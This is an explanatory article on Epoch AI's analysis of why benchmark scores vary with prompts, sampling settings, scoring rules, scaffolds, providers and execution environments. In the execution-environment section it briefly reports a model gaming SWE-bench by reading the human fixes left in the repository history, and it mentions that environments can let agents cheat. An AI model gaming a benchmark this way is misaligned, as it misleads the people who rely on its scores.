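# Epoch AI's "Why benchmarking is hard": how scaffolds, settings and API providers change AI benchmark scores

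## What did Epoch AI examine, and how is a benchmark score produced?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right, and it appears in launch announcements, leaderboards and charts of AI progress. It depends on the model, but also on the software that gave the model the tasks and the company whose computers ran the model. In December 2025, Florian Brand and Jean-Stanislas Denain examined these factors in *Why benchmarking is hard*, a post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

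Epoch has a practical interest in the question because it publishes benchmark scores itself. It opened a public benchmarking hub in November 2024, and Epoch AI (2024) said one reason was that the field often relies on AI labs' own claims about their models. Epoch runs some of the hub's benchmarks itself and collects other results from official leaderboards and primary sources. Its own scores do not always match the developers'. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, Epoch ran it 16 times on a science benchmark and got an average well below Anthropic's published figure. Epoch attributes such gaps to differences in settings but finds it hard to say which ones, because the people who run benchmarks often do not report their settings.

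### The post and the evidence in it

The post appeared in *Gradient Updates*, a weekly Epoch AI newsletter that is shorter and more opinionated than the organisation's formal reports. It gives the views of its two authors, which Epoch does not necessarily share. Denain, whom Epoch AI lists as a senior researcher, leads its Insights team. Brand was a PhD student at Trier University when he and Denain reviewed a coding benchmark for Epoch in June 2025, and has since become a research engineer at the company Prime Intellect.

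Much of the post is a practitioners' account of where benchmark runs differ and go wrong, with figures from other organisations. Brand and Denain added some small experiments, in which they tried different prompts and settings on one model and ran five open-weight models (models anyone can download and host) through a range of hosting companies. They averaged four runs for each, instead of the usual eight to 32, to save money. For their comparison of agent software, they used scores reported by different organisations, as Brand explained in a 2026 talk, *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, so he and Denain did not control the rest of the setup as they did in their own runs.

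OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI hosts, donated the credits for the experiments on its platform. Brand and Denain say they kept full editorial control. This is still a conflict of interest, because the post examines services like OpenRouter. However, they name OpenRouter in connection with several of the faults they found, and they published the data.

### The three benchmarks

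The evidence rests mainly on GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and tau-bench.

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 four-choice questions in GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") and tried to make them hard to answer by searching the web. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts got 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with free use of the web, and experts in the relevant field got 65%. GPQA-Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Blind guessing would score 25%. Each GPQA-Diamond question is worth about half a percentage point (a rise from 60% to 75% is 15 percentage points).

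In May 2026, Epoch called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. The independent evaluator Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. In September 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard were separated by at most 0.75 points, or about one and a half questions, so a small difference in settings could change their order.

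SWE-bench Verified is an agentic benchmark, meaning that the model works over many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. Its 500 tasks are real bug fixes from twelve open-source Python repositories, and nearly half come from the web framework Django. The model receives the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a patch (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). Unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as it should, then determine whether the task is solved. The model does not see these tests, and its patch must pass all of them, both those that failed before the original fix and those that already passed.

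Three people checked every task before it entered the set, but many flawed ones got through. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, while Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts from memory. These problems greatly affect what a score of 80% means, but they matter less when comparing one model under two setups, because both runs use the same flawed tests.

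In tau-bench a second model plays a customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The model under test is the service agent: it has a written company policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. The customer model has an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair, and if only one of the two is possible, prefers whichever saves more money. The agent gets credit if the database ends up with exactly the right change (here, the return of the bottle and nothing else) and if its messages contained the information the customer needed (here, two sums of money). Yao and colleagues write the score of a task as a product,

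r = r_action × r_output,

where each factor is 0 or 1, so half a success counts as a failure. Nobody scripts the conversation, and it can run differently every time. Later versions added a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. *J-tau* (2026), a paper on a Japanese version, notes that even after revisions some tau-bench tasks remain unsolvable or have no single correct outcome.

### One question through a run

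Brand and Denain divide a run into two parts. Benchmark setup covers how the evaluator runs the test, and model access covers how requests reach the model and how the model runs.

Suppose an evaluator wants to ask an open-weight model one chemistry question from GPQA-Diamond. The evaluator will probably use an evaluation library, such as Inspect, which Epoch uses, rather than write the code from scratch. An evaluation library is code that runs many benchmarks on many models. The library inserts the question and its four options into a prompt template, which is standard text with instructions for answering, for instance by ending with the word "Answer" and a letter. It may also add a system message, a general instruction that comes before the question.

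Sampling parameters control how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). At each step the model computes a number z for every possible token, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Two other parameters exclude unlikely tokens: top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. At any temperature above zero, a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so careful evaluators repeat the benchmark and report an average.

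Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. Each request has a token limit, often called max_tokens, which caps the length of the output. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the output stops and there may be no answer to score.

The chemistry question requires little more than one request and one answer. A SWE-bench task also needs a scaffold (often called a harness), which is the software that runs a model as an agent, including its prompts, tools, loop and limits. Claude Code, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are all scaffolds. The maintainers of SWE-bench compare models using mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line and a loop.

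The scaffold Epoch AI has used for *SWE-bench Verified* since an upgrade in February 2026, for example, gives the model a prompt with the bug report, a list of tools, the number of tokens available and an instruction not to change the tests. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, and the scaffold returns the output with a reminder of how many tokens are left. This repeats until the model finishes or uses more than 2 million tokens (20 million for text that the system has already processed and stored), at which point it has to submit its work as it stands. Another evaluator could reasonably have made a different choice at each of these points. Scaffolds also have their own prompts and sampling parameters, so swapping one for another changes several things at once.

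The agent's commands run in an execution environment. For coding tasks this is usually a Docker container, a software package that runs a program as if it were on its own machine. Containers are hard to maintain. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems, and Epoch leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its systems. An environment can also leak the answers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the model IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench in an environment that still contained each project's later history. The model looked up the human fixes in that history. Epoch deletes the history and blocks network access.

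The request then leaves the evaluator's own machines, and model access begins. It travels through an API, the interface one program uses to send requests to another. Most hosts accept the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, which lets an evaluator reach many models with the same code, but this format does not always support everything a particular model can do.

The evaluator may send the request directly to a provider, a company that hosts the model and answers requests over an API, or to an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers through one interface. An aggregator saves a lot of work but adds a layer of software that can have its own bugs. The model's developer is usually one of the providers, and its service, the first-party API, is the natural reference for comparing the others. However, Brand and Denain point out that the first-party API often has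 weaker data security guarantees, so an evaluator with secret test questions may prefer to avoid it.

The provider decides how to deploy the model, and the evaluator normally doesn't see these choices. The provider picks an inference engine, the program that computes the model's output (vLLM and SGLang are common ones), and spreads the model over some number of processors. It also needs the right chat template, which converts a conversation into text with the format and special markers the model was trained on. An outdated template can make a model perform worse without producing an error message.

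The answer is then returned for scoring. For the chemistry question, a short pattern-matching rule searches the text for the letter. If the rule is strict, it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. The unit tests score SWE-bench tasks, and the database check scores tau-bench conversations. For some other benchmarks, such as the factual quiz SimpleQA, a second model grades the answer. The final score is the average over all tasks, and over all runs if there were several.

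### The main claim

Brand and Denain conclude that differences in setup and access "make it hard to compare any two scores on the same benchmark". They write that many of the choices seem to matter little in isolation but can add up across all the stages. Their diagram of the stages marks two components as "high impact": the scaffold and the model provider. The text describes each as having the biggest impact. Both statements can be true if the scaffold is the largest factor in the setup and the provider is the largest in access. Brand and Denain ran no experiment that varied both, so the post does not show which matters more overall.

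"Any two scores" is also a broad claim, and it applies most strongly to agentic benchmarks and open-weight models. Brand and Denain write that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match independent runs. That is somewhat at odds with Epoch's earlier trouble with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it suggests that a simple benchmark can give comparable numbers. A question answered in a single request hardly needs a scaffold. The choice of provider matters mostly for open-weight models, because a model whose parameters are secret can run only at its developer or at companies the developer has chosen.

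## How much do prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules change the score?

Brand and Denain compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond in their post for Epoch AI and found that all four differed, though the benchmark ought to be easy to run consistently. Every evaluator starts from the same questions and answer options, and only has to add instructions, choose sampling parameters and extract a letter from the model's answer.

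| Implementation | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | "Let's think step by step" | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step; end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
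| openbench (Groq) | End with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The gpt-oss code accompanies OpenAI's open-weight model of that name, while the others are evaluation libraries. Openbench uses the simple-evals prompt without the sentence about thinking step by step. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the version for the Inspect library, also derives from simple-evals, and Epoch AI lightly modified that version for its own test.

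Telling a model to think step by step used to matter a lot, because it made the model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. Reasoning models do this anyway, and Brand and Denain say the prompt typically has little effect on them in simple benchmarks. They say it can have a large effect in agentic benchmarks, where the prompt is part of the scaffold.

### Is a six-point spread just noise?

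When Brand and Denain tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss at high reasoning effort, its average GPQA-Diamond score ranged from 74% to 80%. They judged the differences not statistically significant because the benchmark has only 198 questions, and they saw about as much variation even when they kept the implementation the same.

A score on 198 questions is an estimate of how well the model would do on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical size of the error in that estimate. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

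SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n the number of questions. With p = 0.77 and n = 198, one run has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, the errors combine to √(3.0² + 3.0²), or about 4.2 points. A gap of 6 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time, which requires 1.96 standard errors, here 8.3 points. These figures are approximate, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this way of calculating errors is inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

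The 6-point gap is also between the best and worst of several settings, which tends to widen as an evaluator tries more of them. If four settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 3 points, the highest and lowest scores would be about 6 points apart on average.

Prompts and temperatures could still affect the score even though the difference is not significant. On the same assumptions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 points, which includes both zero and a large effect. The benchmark would need about 1,500 questions for a 3-point gap between two single runs to be significant.

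Evaluators can get more out of 198 questions by repeating the run. Miller writes the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) as

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Here x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, σ² is the variance of its results on one question, and K is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term, because the first depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. In an example where the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller finds that four runs halve the variance and that no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it. In that example, a standard error of 3.0 points would fall to 2.1 with four runs and could never fall below 1.7.

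Comparing two setups question by question removes much of the remaining noise. Since both answer the same questions, luck in which questions were selected affects both scores alike and mostly cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this for many pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference with this method is about the same as that of a single score. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, an ordinary comparison of single runs needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Comparing problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

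Brand and Denain used the same questions for every setting, so the calculation for independent runs is too cautious. By Wang's rule, a 6-point gap between two single runs would be 2.0 standard errors, right at the threshold, and the same gap between averages of several runs would be stronger evidence of a real difference. Their better evidence for noise is that scores varied about as much when they changed nothing, but the amount of noise depends on the model. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, reports a standard deviation of only 1.48 points between repeat runs on GPQA, measured on 14 models with three runs each. GPQA was still the noisiest of the eight benchmarks he lists. If gpt-oss were as stable as those models, chance would be unlikely to explain a 6-point spread. An effect of a few points is quite possible, but their experiment is too small to tell whether there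 is one.

### Temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove noise between runs, because doing so can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly varies across the questions, spread evenly from one third to 100%. At temperature 1, it scores 67% on average. At temperature 0, the same model always gives its more probable answer, so it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above one half, and scores 75%.

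With long reasoning, a temperature of zero can do harm because the model may get stuck repeating itself. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. The share of answers with loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that hit the token limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. Compression this heavy damages a model, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. But Lambert notes that Qwen's own model cards warn against greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). lm-evaluation-harness uses a temperature of zero by default for models behind an API.

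In his 2026 talk, Brand said that changing the temperature of the largest open Qwen model from 1 to the recommended 0.6 raised its score by about 3 points, or 10% in relative terms. That implies a starting score of around 30%, so the test was presumably much harder than GPQA-Diamond. He gave no number of runs or margin of error, so his example illustrates the effect but doesn't reliably measure it. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, similarly found that wrong sampling parameters caused many anomalous Kimi scores.

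Other experiments found no significant effect from temperature. Renze, in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice problems to nine models and saw no significant change between temperatures of 0 and 1. In September 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues reported the same for newer models in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They varied temperature and top_p for four models on two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and HellaSwag (common sense), and none of the eight sweeps changed accuracy significantly. Two runs on the same question were either both right or both wrong about 98% of the time, which left little room for temperature to change the score.

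The effect of temperature also depends on whether a model reasons before it answers. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes a test of six models on mechanical engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. The scores of two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The other models did worse at higher temperatures without reasoning, but gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures with medium reasoning effort. An evaluator who sets one temperature for every model will therefore put some at a disadvantage.

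Wang, Baumann and colleagues ran their sweeps to explain why AI systems score differently through the API and on the chat website. They sent identical prompts both ways to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five times each on nine benchmarks. The API scores were 3.4 points higher on average. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower in ChatGPT than through the API. Neither sampling parameters nor system prompts explained the gap. When they added publicly circulated versions of the chat products' prompts to the API requests, the average gap, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Companies may also serve different versions of a model in the two places, which outsiders cannot check. Whatever the cause, a benchmark score obtained through an API is an unreliable guide to the chat product of the same name.

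### Scoring rules

A scoring rule can distort a score more than a badly chosen temperature. Epoch AI's GPQA-Diamond test gives a model credit only if it writes its answer in the form "Answer: C". Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, 10 points below random guessing, because it often got the format wrong. A model that guessed at random and formatted 60% of its answers correctly would get the same score, so the 15% is a poor measure of what Yi-34B-Chat knows about science.

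Some evaluators avoid the format problem by using log-likelihood scoring. Their software computes how probable the model finds each option and counts the most probable one as its answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. But these scores can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompts on seven models. With log-likelihood scoring, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a science quiz, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second model graded written answers instead. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the sensitivity to prompts in earlier research came from the scoring method.

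Their results for GPQA-Diamond are less reassuring. They ranked four open-weight models under each prompt. The average correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.15 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.50 with a model as grader, so the order still depended a good deal on the prompt. Human annotators also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions. Only 52% of those questions got the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 prompts, and a steady average score can hide such changes.

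The scoring setup can even reverse a ranking of base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six small Norwegian models in two ways. One setup hid the answer options from the model and counted correct choices, while the other showed the options and used the probability of the correct one. The setups also combined the results differently. The two rankings were largely opposite. Developers use such scores to choose training data, but this result is weak evidence about the GPQA scores of finished chat models.

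A model used as a grader is more flexible than a pattern-matching rule, but it can also make mistakes. Brand notes that a stronger grader is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The choice of grader may hardly matter when there is a clear answer key. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the grader on ARC-Challenge, the average score of each of the seven models changed by less than a point. Judging which of two responses is better is harder. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a ten-question test in which rewording the grader's instructions changed the majority verdict on two questions with GPT-4o-mini and on three with GPT-4.1-mini.

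Tau-bench uses a second model as the customer, and that model has even more influence because it determines what the service agent is told. In the water bottle task, if the customer model didn't mention its preference for the bigger saving, the agent could lose the point however well it followed the rules. Brand and Denain warn that the choice of customer model can have a sizable effect on the score, but they give no figure.

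### A ten-point gap, and Epoch's own records

In October 2024, Anthropic reported a GPQA-Diamond score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3 points. This 10-point gap is much larger than most of the temperature effects described here. It would be more than two standard errors even if both scores had independent errors of about 3 points, and both organisations used the same questions. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, which supports Epoch's suspicion that the settings differed.

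This need not contradict Brand and Denain's statement, a year later, that developers' scores match independent runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so the prompt had more influence on how it worked through a question. But Brand and Denain do not list the scores they compared or say how close two scores had to be to count as a match. With a standard error of 3 points per run, two scores can agree within the noise even when the real difference is several points.

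Epoch documents its own question-answering runs in more detail than many evaluators do. It uses a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and gives no worked examples, an empty system message, and the default temperature of each model's API. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, and the error bars on its main chart show plus or minus one standard error. Default temperatures differ between models, and an API's default may not be the setting that the model's developer recommends.

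Epoch AI also publishes the code that defines each task and logs of the runs. Anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, which is meant to keep the questions out of AI training data, can open the GPQA-Diamond logs. They show every exchange with the model, how each answer was scored and how many tokens it took. A reader who doubts a score like Yi-34B-Chat's 15% can look for correct answers that the format rule rejected. The logs for MATH Level 5 aren't public because of copyright discussions. The published code is only "extremely close" to what Epoch ran, but Epoch plans to link each run to the exact version of the code.

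## How much does the scaffold change the score?

In their post for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain report much larger differences on agentic benchmarks than on GPQA-Diamond. They write that switching the scaffold changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and 15 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. They say the effect is especially large for weaker models. Later experiments also found large effects for some combinations of model and scaffold, but the typical difference between two well-built scaffolds was smaller.

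### What a scaffold does for a model

A scaffold determines which tools the model can use, what it sees and when it has to stop. SWE-agent, an early scaffold for SWE-bench, has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search tool and an editor that checks code for errors. In their June 2025 review of SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain wrote that such tools work better than standard shell commands. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell. The prompts and tool descriptions it sends to the model at every step take up about 800 tokens, compared with 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code, according to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

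The history of commands and outputs grows at every step and can exceed the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Claude Code and OpenCode shorten the older history when it gets close to this limit. Mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so the attempt ends when the history exceeds the window. With the small open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts at hard SWE-bench tasks ended this way, though mostly on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds. Shortening can also go wrong. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in a scaffold called Nanobot. In 38 of them, Nanobot replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had seen it.

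Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the two other scaffolds that Liu and Han tested, and they suspect that the limit on the length of a single response caused the gap. When a response hit this limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts. This increase fits their explanation but is not statistically significant.

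Models also do better with tools they were trained with. In his 2026 talk, Brand said that OpenAI trains its latest GPT models inside its own scaffold, Codex, so they are more familiar with its tools than with any alternative. When Epoch ran SWE-bench with SWE-agent's tools in 2025, some models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools properly. Qwen3.8-27B had similar trouble in *Harness-Bench*, where it scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in another scaffold, Goose. In 261 Goose runs it made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, nearly all of them to read a file. OpenCode has a file-reading tool, but in Goose the model had to read files through the shell, as other models did. These calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap, and in other runs the model worked out what to do but did not do it.

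Models with narrow training can gain a lot from a familiar scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. This advantage is harder to find in the leading commercial models. On *Harness-Bench*'s general tasks, none of the three GPT-5.6 models got its best score in Codex. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard SWE-bench tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

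### Where the 11 and 15 points come from

Brand and Denain compared scores for Kimi K2 Thinking from three sources: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the maintainers of SWE-bench, who used mini-SWE-agent; and the model's developer, Moonshot. Moonshot's score was 15 points higher than the lowest, a gap Brand equated with six to nine months of progress in AI models.

The three organisations may also have used different sampling parameters, token limits, providers or subsets of the tasks, although he described the scaffold as the only thing that changed. Moonshot had more reason than the others to search for settings that suited its model. The 15-point difference is therefore between whole setups, and these scores don't show how much of it the scaffold caused.

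The June 2025 review has the same weakness. Under the heading "Scaffolds matter as much as models", Brand and Denain wrote that a good scaffold can add up to 20%, and gave three examples. Claude 3.7 went from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. GPT-4o went from 23% in SWE-agent to 33.2% in Agentless, which leads the model through fixed steps instead of letting it choose its own. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch's run, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. This last gap, almost 25 points, is larger than the stated maximum and again comes from comparing two organisations' results. Brand and Denain also noted that some scaffolds generate several solutions and pick the best, so part of a scaffold's advantage may come from using more compute on each task.

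*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the post's figures as if they measured the effect of the scaffold alone, calling them "scaffold-only variation" found by independent monitoring. The paper also reports its own experiment, which is better evidence.

### Experiments that vary only the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold passed the whole history to the model and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried after errors. The full one also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. The scores are percentages, averaged over two runs.

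| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 8.5 |

Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the scaffold often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar strength.

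The study's design favours that result. The researchers chose three models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, and built the scaffolds to differ in features they expected to matter. They acknowledge that the ratio of 7.8 is not universal. The agents were also limited to 50 steps and 4,096 tokens per response. In the minimal scaffold, models often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, so a higher step limit might have reduced the gap.

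Zhang and colleagues also count six cases, out of nine possible, in which two models swapped places between scaffolds. Three of these swaps depend on a half-point lead, which equals one task in one of the two runs. A lead that small can easily be chance, because an agent rarely solves exactly the same tasks twice.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by three models in two scaffolds. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at a temperature of zero. Two attempts at a task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and the small differences grew into different solutions. An improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may therefore be noise, but this variation alone can't explain a gap of 11 or 15 points.

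Liu and Han used such reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and reran at least one combination per model unchanged. On the 45 hard tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of scaffold and 26% for a change of model. They also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks, which allowed a more precise comparison. For eight of the twelve pairs of scaffolds, the 90% confidence intervals ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. This is strong evidence against a large general effect among finished scaffolds, though a difference of 2 or 3 points could still exist for a particular model.

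OpenCode was the worst scaffold for Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. On the other 445 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the scaffold by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

Other comparisons show how much the answer depends on which models and scaffolds are in the test:

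- Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The best and worst scaffold were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The model explained 2.7% of the variance in outcomes and the scaffold 0.3%. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.
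- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes an analysis across many benchmarks, adjusted for their difficulty. The gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result for closely matched models.
- On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the effect was much larger. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace, who registered the design in advance and found differences of up to 28 points between three scaffolds for the same model.

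The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), or HAL, also shows large gaps. It covers 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives that model 42.2% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 33.3% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. The page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)* gives 44.4% and 28.9%. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so these gaps are only four and seven tasks. Liu and Han calculate that on their own 45 tasks, a test would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. The HAL figures are therefore compatible with a large effect but do not measure it well.

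### Are weaker models affected more?

*Harness-Bench* is the broadest test of this claim. Yao, Tan and colleagues ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen).

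Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because a model that fails in one or two scaffolds gets both a lower average and a larger spread, even if it is otherwise strong. Qwen had the lowest average of the ten because of its scores in Goose and Nanobot, but it beat Gemma-4-31B in four of the seven scaffolds, and its best score was more than 5 points above Gemma's. Its low average seems to reflect a poor match with two scaffolds more than a weak model. *Harness-Bench* also ran each combination only once, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

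The pattern does appear elsewhere. Inkling was the weakest of the three models in Dan and colleagues' comparison and had by far the largest spread. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of Liu and Han's seven, varied by about 2 points on their larger set of tasks. But a model that solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most 5 points from a better scaffold, so its score may be stable because the tasks are too easy. Strong models did vary more when Yao, Tan and colleagues counted only tasks completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest average score, varied by 9.1 points on this measure, and GLM-5.3 varied by 13.5.

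### The machine the agent runs on

The Epoch AI post rates the effect of the execution environment as moderate and says it typically matters little unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* showed that an ordinary setting can matter too. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same and ran the benchmark at six resource levels, from the exact recommendation to no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest level to the loosest.

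The gain had two causes, fewer crashes and a wider range of workable solutions. At the strictest setting, the system stopped any container that exceeded its allowance even briefly, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points. Agents could now use solutions that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests.

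On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data science packages, which exceeds a tight memory limit before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects which model scores higher, as well as the scores themselves. Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. The company advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

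Time limits can have a larger effect. Brand describes a test of GPT-5.2 in which the model did worse at higher reasoning effort because it ran out of time. When the evaluator made the limits five times as long, the score rose by 15 points. A slow API or slow hardware also uses up the allotted time, so a model may be able to do less work for one evaluator than for another with identical limits.

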